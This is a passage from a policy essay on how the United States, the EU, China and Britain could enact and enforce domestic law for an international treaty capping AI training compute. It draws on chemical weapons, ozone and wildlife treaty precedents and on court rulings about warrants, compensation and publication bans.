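An automatic link has the opposite problem, because a foreign official could change what counts as a crime in Lyon. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise compute thresholds, and that a vetoed California bill would have let a state agency do the same. But those officials work within the same political system as the people they regulate.

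A sensible compromise would be to let the national authority adopt any treaty threshold between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP by published order, unless parliament annulled the order within 60 days. A threshold below 10^23 FLOP would need a new vote, and nobody would be punished for training completed before the order was published. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate, that tenfold range would last about two years, after which parliament would have to decide whether it still supported the policy.

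### Three arguments for enactment

One argument for domestic law is that a treaty won't work without it, because officials can't control private companies without new powers. India's government made that case for its chemical weapons act. According to the act's statement of reasons, published by the legal database Indian Kanoon, the government had to collect data continuously from industrial units "scattered all over the country".

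A treaty doesn't always need a new domestic law. The United States ratified the Montreal Protocol in April 1988, and that August the Environmental Protection Agency issued the first rules under the existing Clean Air Act. Congress added stronger provisions in 1990. But American export controls, which can keep a chip from leaving the country, can't stop a training run inside it, and Bullock and colleagues concluded that comprehensive licensing of compute would almost certainly need a new statute. Most of a compute treaty would therefore need new law to give officials the necessary powers, though they may still not use them.

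**Enacting a treaty in domestic law makes coercion lawful.** Before police search a warehouse, its owner should be able to find out what the law forbids and what the police may do. In a monist country, where treaties can apply without implementing laws, a precise, published treaty could provide this information. The MIRI draft could not, because it leaves many details to annexes and lets its agency keep changing the list of permitted training methods.

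Being lawful is not enough to make enforcement legitimate, since a parliament could lawfully authorise searches without warrants and ten-year sentences for harmless experiments. The case for implementing law therefore supports an act that limits officials as well as empowering them. Such an act needs rights of appeal and protection for secrets as much as it needs a right to enter buildings.

**An implementing act gives elected representatives a say.** The owner of seventeen H100s consents to a treaty only indirectly, through a long chain of voters, legislators, council members and staff. An implementing act shortens that chain because her representatives vote on the rule that applies to her, the penalty for breaking it and her right to appeal.

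This argument bears most directly on legitimacy, and it has the most demanding premises. Voters must have chosen the legislators freely. The legislators must know what they are voting on and be able to refuse. Their vote must also cover the rules that officials later enforce, which is why the limited updating rule matters.

### Objections to relying on legislatures

Legislatures often approve treaties with little scrutiny. Congress passed the American act on chemical weapons in October 1998 as part of a huge spending bill, although the Senate had approved a separate version the year before. Pressure to approve is greatest after ratification, because a refusal then puts the country in breach. A vote with no realistic chance of refusal is weak evidence of consent, but legislators who accept the treaty as a whole can still improve the law where the treaty leaves details open. They could shorten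 the deadline for appeals, for example, or require the authority to publish how many sites it searched.

Delay is a more serious objection for AI than for chemical weapons. The United States took eighteen months after ratification to pass its implementing act, partly because President Clinton vetoed an earlier version that Congress had attached to sanctions over missile exports to Iran. American companies filed their first industrial declarations in 2000, about three years late. India took almost four years to pass its act. At the past rate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about fivefold in eighteen months, so a threshold that was right at ratification would by then be too high.

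Legislators can also weaken a treaty when they write the law that implements it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a party no right to refuse a surprise inspection, but the American act implementing it lets the president refuse one that might threaten national security. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress wrote similar exemptions for a compute treaty, the Chinese legislature would have an obvious reason to copy them.

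Governments have a reason to read each other's implementing laws early. If the United States writes an exemption into a public law, other governments can see what it is prepared to accept, whereas a president who planned to block inspectors could keep quiet until they arrived. The treaty agency could compare each act with an agreed model and report the differences before anyone gave up any chips.

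Where elections are not free, passing a law is almost no evidence that the public consents to it. A law passed by China's National People's Congress wouldn't give a researcher in Hangzhou a meaningful say, but she could still learn from it which experiments were illegal, and foreign inspectors could hold officials to its text. The arguments about effectiveness and lawful coercion therefore apply in part to China, though the law offers little protection if the courts won't enforce it against the government.

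### What three treaty systems have achieved

The chemical convention has the most detailed record. The OPCW's figures show slow progress on the seven basic measures.

| Parties with | 2013 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws covering all seven measures | 107 | 130 |
| Laws covering some | 35 | 36 |
| No reported legislation | 47 | 27 |

Most of the gain came early. The OPCW (2019) had already counted 122 parties with complete laws. At the average pace since 2013, the remaining 63 parties would take another 33 years to complete theirs.

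Governments find it much easier to designate a national authority than to give it powers. All parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention except Somalia have one, but only 150 have full criminal penalties for breaking the main prohibitions, and 118 have laws that fully secure inspectors' access to industrial sites. Some of the others have less need for an access law because they have no relevant chemical industry.

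Kenya has a national authority but no reported legislation. If the same were true under a compute treaty, the agency would have a contact in Kenya, but perhaps nobody would have the legal power to enter a data centre in Nairobi.

The OPCW attributes the delays to other political priorities, elections, staff turnover, disagreement between ministries and a shortage of people who can draft the laws. Of the 27 parties without reported legislation, 25 have at some point told the OPCW that they were drafting some. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped their drafts and are starting again. These are ordinary problems, and a model act would help with some of them.

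The figures may also make governments look better than they should, because governments report on themselves. The OPCW reviews the laws they send and queries inconsistencies, but if a party doesn't reply, the OPCW generally leaves the previous year's entry unchanged. Only nine of the 27 parties replied in 2025.

The United States, China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates all have complete chemical weapons laws, which is more encouraging for a compute treaty than the total number of countries that have them. Most of the countries with gaps probably have few AI chips. But chips are easy to ship, so a developer could look for the country with the weakest law. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes banning chip exports to uncertified countries, which would give a government a reason to legislate before the data centres arrived.

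In 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 required every UN member to pass and enforce laws against people or groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. No country had to ratify it, because the UN Charter lets the Council bind all members on matters of international security.

The chair of the UN 1540 Committee (2025), which oversees the resolution, said in November 2025 that 185 states had submitted reports. The reports describe measures that governments have taken or plan to take, so a report doesn't prove that a law exists. In an August briefing, the UN 1540 Committee (2025) said 156 states had named a contact for the resolution.

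Checking all this takes staff, but the committee's expert group had only six of its nine members in March, according to Security Council Report (2026), an independent organisation that follows the Council. The committee is now updating its tables of national measures for a full review in 2027. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reported that several Council members saw persistent challenges.

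The Council could use the same method for AI chips, which would cover even countries that refused to join a treaty. But fifteen governments would then be telling every parliament what to enact, and any of the five permanent members could block the measure. A parliament has less say when it has to pass a law its country never agreed to than when it implements a treaty its country joined.

Under CITES, the wildlife trade convention, a national law must at least designate the responsible authorities, prohibit illegal trade, punish it, and allow officials to confiscate the specimens. The CITES secretariat places laws that generally meet these requirements in Category 1, those that meet some but not all in Category 2, and those that generally fail to meet them in Category 3. Countries with poor laws can face a recommendation that others suspend wildlife trade with them.

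The grades are simple to understand, and the penalty is more like a loss of chip supplies than any penalty in the other two systems. National laws also have to deal with a list that contained 6,610 animal and 34,310 plant species in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species*.

But the grades measure only what is written in the law. The February 2025 table puts China in Category 1, although its officials accepted the fraudulent chimpanzee permits issued by officials in Guinea, which is not in Category 1 (CITES, 2025). A compute treaty should grade enforcement separately, for example by recording how many illegal clusters the authorities found and what happened to the owners.

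### Does legislation improve compliance?

Countries with good implementing laws may comply better because they were more willing or able to comply in the first place. This selection effect can make a law look effective even if it has no effect on compliance.

Suppose 50 capable governments have a 90 per cent rate of compliance with a treaty and 50 weaker ones have a 30 per cent rate, whether or not they pass an implementing law. If 40 of the capable governments and 10 of the weaker ones pass the law, 39 of those 50 will comply, compared with 21 of the 50 without it. The law causes none of this 36-percentage-point gap, which arises because more of the capable governments passed it.

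Political scientists have argued for decades over whether treaties change what states do. In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that high compliance may only mean that states choose treaties requiring little change. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund commitment against certain currency restrictions were less likely to impose them. Jana von Stein reanalysed the evidence in 2005 and attributed much of the apparent effect to selection, meaning that countries already likely to comply were more likely to accept the commitment. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year that an effect remained when they compared similar countries.

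Those studies examined treaty commitments, not implementing laws. In 2018, Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky came closer when they studied the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials. They surveyed foreign companies in Vietnam with a method that let managers admit to bribery without identifying themselves. Most of the convention's member countries had already had anti-bribery laws for years when the OECD began a round of reviews that concentrated on enforcement. After the reviews began, bribery fell among companies from member countries relative to other companies.

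Comparing changes over time reduces the selection problem, because a country's lasting advantages are the same before and after. The result suggests that outside scrutiny of enforcement can have an effect that a law alone does not. There seems to be no comparable study of chemical weapons laws, and corporate bribery is only a rough guide to how an AI developer would behave.

An implementing act is a poor restraint on the government that passed it. OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian government forces used chemical weapons after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Syria has still reported no implementing legislation. Russia has a complete set of implementing laws, but Britain holds Russian military intelligence officers responsible for the Salisbury nerve agent attack. Russia denies involvement. A national compute law could stop a company in either country from training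 a banned model, but other governments would still need inspectors and intelligence to stop a secret project in the defence ministry.

### Before or after ratification

Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996 and ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention the following month. This order gave Parliament a real chance to refuse, and Britain had the necessary powers when its obligations began. The United States and India ratified first and legislated later. That let them join sooner, but until they legislated, they couldn't fully enforce their treaty obligations at home.

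Legislating before ratifying is better for a compute treaty, mainly because of the 120-day deadline. If the United States ratified first and then took as long to pass a law as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, it would miss the deadline by more than a year. China might reasonably suspect that the delay was deliberate.

A country that passed its implementing act before the treaty took effect could end up restricting its own companies while it waited for a rival that never joined. To avoid this, the act could delay the training limits until the treaty entered into force for both the United States and China. Each government could read the other's act before both ratified on the same day.

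A public law with a delayed start would also give owners advance notice and a chance to hide their chips. The duty to report clusters and a ban on moving them without notice should therefore begin as soon as the act passes. If the treaty then failed, the country would have a register of its chips and would have given up very little computing power.

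## Constitutional tests in the United States, Europe and China

A legislature can pass such an act only if the country's constitution gives it the power. Once the act is in force, a company may ask a court to strike it down. American courts have decided several relevant cases, including some about the chemical weapons and ozone treaties.

### Three ways for the United States to join

The US president can make a treaty if two-thirds of the senators present consent. In a full Senate, 34 senators can block one. The 17 least populous states, with about 7 per cent of Americans, elect that many. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26 and attached 28 conditions. In 1999 it rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests.

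Both houses of Congress can instead approve an agreement by simple majority, though ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress used this route in 1972 for the interim agreement that froze the numbers of American and Soviet missile launchers. It would suit a compute treaty better because Congress could approve the agreement and enact the implementing law in one bill. It would also give the House of Representatives a vote, which the House does not have on a treaty that goes only to the Senate.

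The president can also make some agreements alone. In 1981 the United States ended the hostage crisis with Iran partly by moving Americans' lawsuits against Iran to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld this, largely because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims. It has never accepted that a president may cap private computing. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorized it. A president who halted training runs under a deal with Xi would face the same objection. A 1961 statute also requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the country accepts militarily significant limits on its armaments. A cap that covered El Capitan, the nuclear weapons computer, might be such a limit.

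So a presidential agreement is enough for a channel to report AI incidents, but probably not for a cap.

Presidents have found it easier to leave treaties than to join them. George W. Bush didn't ask the Senate before withdrawing from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge when Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. But a president can't repeal a statute, so if Congress wrote the implementing act to survive withdrawal, American companies would still have to obey the cap, and China would have more reason to trust it.

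### Migratory birds and a poisoned door handle

In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then made a bird treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, to stop him from enforcing the new law. In Missouri v. Holland (1920), the Supreme Court ruled against the state by seven votes to two, holding that Congress may pass laws needed to carry out a valid treaty, even if it could not have passed them without one.

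Congress would hardly need this power for a large data centre, because it can already regulate business that crosses state lines. In 2005 the Court even let it ban cannabis that patients grew at home for their own use, so it could probably regulate a private cluster of seventeen H100s too. Missouri v. Holland is mainly useful as a fallback if the courts reject that argument.

A treaty doesn't let Congress override individual rights. In Reid v. Covert (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for two women whom the military had tried abroad, without juries, for killing their servicemen husbands. The government had defended the trials partly by citing agreements with the host countries. Four justices wrote that no agreement with a foreign country could free the government from the Constitution's limits.

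Bond v. United States (2014) shows how a law implementing a treaty can go wrong in an ordinary prosecution. After Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband had made her close friend pregnant, she put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, letter box and front-door handle at least 24 times. The chemicals burned the friend's thumb once. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

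All nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Six reasoned that Congress had not clearly said that the act covered a local assault that the state could prosecute. The other three thought the act did cover Bond's conduct but was unconstitutional in her case.

A compute cap is less vulnerable to this objection because it sets a numerical limit, and a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP clearly exceeds a cap of 10^24. The MIRI draft's ban on research into better algorithms is much more vulnerable. Read literally, such a ban might cover a student who finds a slightly faster training method on her laptop. A court would probably read the act narrowly to exclude her, unless Congress had expressly included people like her. The court would then have to decide whether the Constitution allowed that.

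### Why an international order needs a statute behind it

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, took part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. A treaty required the police to tell him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, but they never did. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of about fifty other Mexicans. President Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

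In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with rulings of the International Court of Justice, but the majority held that carrying out this promise was up to Congress and the president, and that courts could not apply it as law. It also held that the president could not make it law alone. Texas executed Medellín that August, and the United States was in breach of its obligations.

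Suppose the treaty agency finds that a Californian company is conducting an illegal training run and orders it to stop. The company could ignore both the order and a letter from the president repeating it, unless a statute gave an official the power to enforce the order. The MIRI draft's promise to "not permit" illegal runs applies to governments, much like the promise in the Charter. Congress could solve the problem in advance by requiring the national authority to issue its own order within, say, 48 hours of the agency's, and letting the company challenge that order in an American court.

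### When the council lowers the threshold

The closest American precedent for a changing compute threshold concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide gas that farmers inject into soil before planting and that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, rich countries had to stop making and using it by 2005, except in amounts that the parties agreed to allow for "critical uses".

In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes. Up to 7,659 could be newly produced or imported, and the other 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties also agreed that governments should consider available stocks when granting exemptions. The Environmental Protection Agency nevertheless authorised all 7,659 new tonnes without subtracting the rest of the national stockpile, which was apparently at least as large as the whole year's allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC),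 an environmental group, sued.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRDC, holding that the treaty parties' decisions were political commitments that American courts could not enforce. The judges imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, followed by a meeting at which diplomats agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour. They wrote that nobody would say this agreement had changed American law.

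Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) noted the attention lawyers were paying to the court's constitutional warning. The court warned that if the decisions were law, Congress might have given lawmaking power to a foreign body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate. It interpreted the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether Congress could do either.

If Congress wrote a limit of 10^24 FLOP into an act and the council then lowered its limit to 10^23, an American company could still lawfully train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

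Congress could try to accept later changes in advance, as it did in the Clean Air Act. The Act defines the Montreal Protocol to include "adjustments", which are changes to the control schedules that the parties can make without new ratifications. But for methyl bromide, Congress barred any phase-out schedule stricter than the one in effect on 21 October 1998. The NRDC case didn't test the Act's advance acceptance of adjustments, because both sides agreed that the decisions in dispute weren't adjustments.

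Congress would be safer letting an American agency set the threshold within a limited range, like the one suggested earlier for implementing acts. The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to delegate such choices if it gives officials an intelligible principle to follow, and did so again in 2025 in a case about telephone subsidies.

The remaining problem is that US rulemaking may be too slow for an emergency. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), which reviews a proposal by OpenAI, points out that federal agencies cannot rewrite binding rules at will. They must normally give notice, take comments and justify each change. This often takes a year or more, but an emergency limit under the MIRI draft lapses after 30 days. The law has exceptions for urgency and foreign affairs, but a company could sue over whether they applied. Congress should instead write a specific emergency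 procedure, under which the agency publishes its reasons at once, takes comments while the order is in force, and lets the order lapse if the council does not renew it.

### Who could get into an American court

A company that has to stop a training run can plainly sue. Someone who thinks the government is letting companies break the cap would find it harder to sue, because she must show that the failure to enforce it harms her in particular.

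NRDC used statistics to show that its members faced enough harm for it to sue. The industry put the lifetime risk of skin cancer from the 2005 exemption at 1 in 200,000, and the government put it at 1 in 129,000. Because the group had nearly half a million members, the D.C. Circuit inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer. There is no accepted model of how much one training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP raises a person's chance of dying, so American courts would hear mostly from people who think the treaty is too strict. Officials who expect lawsuits from only that side have a reason to be lenient.

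Congress can partly correct this by making officials publish information. In 1998 the Supreme Court let voters sue because they could not get information that a statute arguably required a lobbying group to disclose. If the act required the authority to publish every approval and refusal, a citizen could sue over a missing entry without proving that a model endangered her.

The duty would have to be explicit. NRDC also complained that the government had hidden the size of the methyl bromide stockpile. The judges accepted the secrecy because an existing regulation barred disclosure while a separate lawsuit over the information was pending. A government could keep national chip totals secret in the same way.

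### The 1998 chemical weapons act as a template

The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which prosecutors misused against Bond, is still the best American model for international inspections. Officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials need an administrative warrant, which a magistrate grants on evidence that the treaty covers the site and that inspectors chose it properly. If the owner refuses a surprise inspection, they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause, meaning specific reasons to expect evidence of a violation.

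The act also lets owners sue the US government for property taken or harm done by international inspectors, who generally have immunity themselves. An official who knowingly leaks protected business information can go to prison for up to five years. A compute act could copy all of this with few changes.

It should not copy the president's power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The convention already protects secrets through "managed access", which lets a government cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random. A right to refuse the whole visit goes much further. In a compute treaty, a president would be most tempted to use it at the military sites that other countries most wanted to see.

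The ban on sending samples abroad is easier to adapt. The equivalent rule would bar saved copies of a model from leaving the country, which American laboratories would demand anyway. Inspectors could still test the copies at a jointly supervised facility in the United States. But the rule would need an exception for the hashes and test results that foreign governments use to check the inspectors' work. Without it, those governments would have to rely on the American government's assurances.

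### Searching data centres and warehouses

The warrants in the 1998 act reflect the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, including those of businesses. In 1978 the Supreme Court sided with an Idaho contractor who had refused to let a workplace safety inspector in without a warrant. But it held that an inspector can get a warrant without evidence of wrongdoing, by showing that the site was chosen under a neutral plan. Random inspections of declared data centres should therefore be lawful.

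Getting a warrant to search for a hidden cluster would be harder. If intelligence agencies had narrowed its location to 200 buildings, each would have a 0.5 per cent chance of containing it, far too low for probable cause. Officials would need more evidence about a particular building, such as its power use or a delivery record. The heat it gives off might also be evidence. In 1986 the Supreme Court let the government photograph a chemical plant from the air without a warrant, but in 2001 it required one before agents could point a heat camera at a house to detect lamps for growing cannabis. If better algorithms moved dangerous training into people's homes, the treaty would become harder to enforce legally as well as technically.

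Congress also couldn't order state or local police to look for chips. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs check the backgrounds of gun buyers, and a treaty would probably not change that. The federal government would have to use its own agents or persuade the states to help.

Monitoring built into chips could reduce the need for physical searches, but it raises its own privacy questions. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) proposes limiting it to a few critical items, such as snapshots of the model's weights or whether a run has passed a compute threshold, and excluding the training data. A snapshot of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, is far more sensitive than a yes-or-no answer about a threshold, which reveals almost nothing, because the weights are the model itself.

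It's also unsettled whether the government could compel a chipmaker to build in such monitoring or cooperate with it. As Bernabei and colleagues recall, the FBI demanded in 2016 that Apple help unlock a terrorism suspect's iPhone, then paid someone else to open it before a court had decided the dispute.

### Paying for secrets and chips

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that such property can include trade secrets. Monsanto could claim compensation for pesticide data it had given a regulator under a promise of confidentiality, but not for data it submitted knowing that the regulator might use or disclose them. Under the MIRI draft, everything inspectors learned would go to the Chinese government, so Congress would have to warn companies clearly or risk enormous compensation claims. Even with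 a warning, laboratories would try to reveal as little as possible. Confidential checks by the agency's own staff would be cheaper and easier to defend.

A ban on large training runs probably wouldn't require compensation if owners could still use their chips for other work. In 1979 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with the feathers of protected birds, even those traders already owned, partly because the traders could keep them. Confiscating lawfully owned chips probably would require compensation, since the Court held in 2015 that the government had to pay growers for raisins it took to support prices. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion. Chips used in an illegal run could be forfeited without payment. An order to move lawful chips to a declared site lies somewhere between a limit on use and a seizure, and its cost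 would be hard to predict.

### Limits on publishing research

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the American government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The strongest precedent for such a ban is from 1979, when a federal judge barred the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

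A compute act could stop a researcher from running an illegal experiment without restricting what she writes. It could also impose secrecy rules on government jobs and classified contracts. A general ban on publishing better training algorithms would be much harder to defend in court, because the same algorithms help people build translation programs and medical models. Preventing extinction is as strong a reason for a restriction as a government could have, but a court would still ask for evidence that the particular article creates the danger and that no milder restriction would prevent it.

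If Congress wanted such a power, its best chance would be a short order against a named method, followed within days by a closed hearing before a judge. Even that might fail, and it would come too late for a discovery already posted online or published abroad. A treaty that depends on keeping algorithms secret would therefore need restrictions that American courts may not allow.

### What the bills in Congress would supply

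Congress had passed none of its main bills on frontier AI by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status | Main contribution | Weakness for a compute treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Summary published on 19 November | Independent evaluation | No binding federal safety standards |
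| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Approval before release | A dangerous model can exist before anyone applies |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer | Limits on development and government evaluators inside companies | Most measures start after 18 months |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that vary with the size of the developer. Trahan later revised the bill, and Targeted News Service carried her announcement that the full text would follow the summary. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January must start again.

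The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a treaty needs. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could make companies set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so the center could probably impose something like a training cap. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also proposes civil penalties, due process and emergency authority against serious and immediate dangers.

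Even so, a company could argue that a power to regulate dangerous models doesn't cover a limit adopted only because an international council asked for it. Congress would need to make treaty compliance a lawful reason for a limit. It would also need to add verification provisions, since the comparison of the three bills describes no national chip register, warrants for foreign inspectors or reporting to a treaty agency. The 18-month wait before most of the act applies is also a problem, because the largest training runs will be eight times bigger by then if they keep doubling in size every six months.

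### How the state laws fit in

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law, SB 53, is already in force and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI limit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, which gives regulators information but doesn't limit training.

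The penalties are also small. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the state laws cap liability at $1 million to $3 million, while a federal draft from June would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million, so even a $3 million fine would add less than 3 per cent to that cost.

The state laws are still broader than the federal proposals in some respects. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the same June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, while the states use revenue only to identify large developers, which have further duties. A well-funded start-up with no customers could therefore have escaped the federal rules.

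Proposals in Congress have moved away from overriding state laws. According to the newsletter Policy Gradients, the original FRONTIER Act would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. None of the three later bills would displace stronger state laws. Khan reasonably warns that if Congress cancels the state rules before federal evaluators are ready, nobody will enforce either set for a while.

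A compute treaty could leave most state laws alone. States may not make treaties, and a federal treaty would override any state rules that obstructed it. California could keep requiring stricter safety reports, but it couldn't bar inspectors whom the treaty admitted. Congress should write this into the federal act, because otherwise a company could use doubt about which law prevails to delay an inspection.

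### The European Union

The Council, which represents the member governments, authorises negotiations for an EU treaty and later decides whether to conclude it. For most subjects this takes a qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The European Parliament must also consent if the treaty covers a field, such as AI, in which it normally legislates jointly with the Council.

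The harder question is competence, the legal power to act in a field. The EU has exclusive power to make treaties that could affect its own common rules, and it has had common rules on AI since it passed the AI Act in 2024. The EU itself signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI that September, but the convention leaves out national defence. National security remains the responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act excludes military systems. A compute treaty that covered secret army projects would therefore probably need approval from both the EU and its 27 members. When a trade agreement with Canada needed such approval in 2016, the Belgian region of Wallonia held up its signing. The EU could join the civilian part of a compute treaty first, but other powers might object to waiting for military projects, such as those of the French defence ministry, to be covered.

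The AI Act already provides some of the rules and enforcement powers that a treaty would need. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission, test the models, assess their risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and it can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

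The Act mainly regulates models on the European market, and it exempts models that developers use only for scientific research. It doesn't ban training above any amount of computation, or require licences for training runs or registration of chips. The Lyon company's drug model, at 5 × 10^23 FLOP, would fall well below the threshold. A law implementing the treaty would have to cover research and internal projects, and give foreign inspectors a right to enter.

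The Commission can amend the threshold itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period they can extend by three more. This procedure is suitable for updating an existing duty. Lowering the threshold for a ban by a factor of ten would be a more basic political choice, and European courts require the legislature to make the essential choices itself.

European courts are otherwise more open than American ones to decisions by treaty bodies. In 1990 the EU's Court of Justice held that clear decisions of a joint council with Turkey could give Turkish workers rights they could enforce in national courts. A decision that restricted the Lyon company would be harder to apply this way, because any penalty would require a European or French law.

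The same court insists on fair procedure. In 2008 it annulled an EU regulation insofar as it froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom a UN Security Council committee had linked to terrorism. He had seen no evidence against him and had not been given an effective hearing. If the treaty agency ordered the EU to seize a French company's chips on secret evidence, the company could rely on Kadi's case. The Council, the Commission, the Parliament or a member state can also ask the court to review a treaty before the EU joins. In 2017 the court found that an agreement to send airline passengers' data to Canada breached European privacy rights. A duty to pass French code and data to two foreign governments could be challenged in the same way.

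### China

China's constitution gives the power to ratify treaties and important agreements to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members that usually meets every two months. The foreign ministry and other relevant ministries prepare the text, the State Council (the cabinet) reviews it, and the president formally ratifies it after the committee decides. Under the 1990 law on treaty procedure, an agreement that conflicted with Chinese statutes had to go to the committee. The State Council could approve many less important agreements, and ministries could sign some in their own names.

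A compute treaty would restrict companies and military research, so the Standing Committee would almost certainly have to vote on it. The committee is very unlikely to reject a treaty once the Communist Party's leaders have agreed to it, though it has voted down legislation before. In April 1999, an amendment to the Highway Law that would have introduced a fuel tax fell one vote short. The committee passed it six months later.

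China's constitution doesn't say whether courts can apply treaties directly, and in practice the country carries out technical treaties through statutes and regulations. For chemical weapons, the State Council issued regulations in December 1995, a year before the Standing Committee approved the convention. The industry ministry proposes the lists of controlled chemicals, and the State Council approves them. A compute threshold could be set the same way and changed within days. Ministries have already written FLOP limits for the draft export list and consulted companies about them.

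China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which the State Council and its ministries do not control. An industry ministry with full authority over a data centre in Hangzhou would have none over a computer on a military base, so the treaty would need a separate commitment from the commission.

A Chinese company can sue a ministry that refuses it a licence, though only in courts that the Party supervises. The law on administrative lawsuits also bars challenges to generally binding rules and to acts of state in defence and foreign affairs. So the company could argue that officials had miscounted its FLOP, but it couldn't ask a court to strike down the threshold.

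### Britain

In Britain's dualist system, ministers negotiate and ratify treaties, and Parliament legislates separately. A 2010 act normally requires the government to lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can block ratification indefinitely by repeatedly voting against it, while the House of Lords can only make ministers explain themselves.

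The separate vote on the act implementing a compute treaty would be the stronger check, because MPs can amend an act but not a treaty. The act could let a minister change the threshold by order. A company could ask a court to quash an order that exceeded the minister's powers, but British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament.

### Who approves, who sues and who changes the number

| | Who must approve the treaty | Who can sue | Who can change a domestic threshold |
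|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Two-thirds of senators present, or a majority of both houses | Companies under restriction, and others who can show a particular harm | Congress, or an agency within limits set by Congress |
| European Union | The Council and the Parliament, and probably all 27 members if the treaty covers defence | Companies that a decision targets, and others through national courts | The legislature, or the Commission within limits and subject to objection |
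| China | The Standing Committee | A company refused a licence, though it can't challenge the threshold | The State Council, or a ministry with its approval |
| United Kingdom | Ministers, unless the Commons objects, with a separate act for domestic law | Companies affected by an official decision or order | Parliament, or a minister if the act allows it |

These differences would matter most when the council changed a limit. Suppose it lowered the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP on 1 March. China could stop its companies that week. The Commission might need three to six months after adopting its own measure, and an American agency following its normal procedure could take until the next spring. Until then, Chinese officials would see American companies lawfully doing what Chinese companies could not, and they might reasonably take it for cheating.

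The treaty should therefore set a common starting date for ordinary changes, late enough for the slowest party to finish its procedure. For emergencies, every party would need a standby power already in its law, and no government should have to apply an emergency limit until the others have shown that their standby powers work. The American and European delays are also useful because they give companies and universities time to see the reasons for a new limit and contest them. Researchers in Hangzhou would get that chance only if the treaty required every party to publish a proposed limit and take comments before applying it.

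## How state control, licences and ledgers can be balanced

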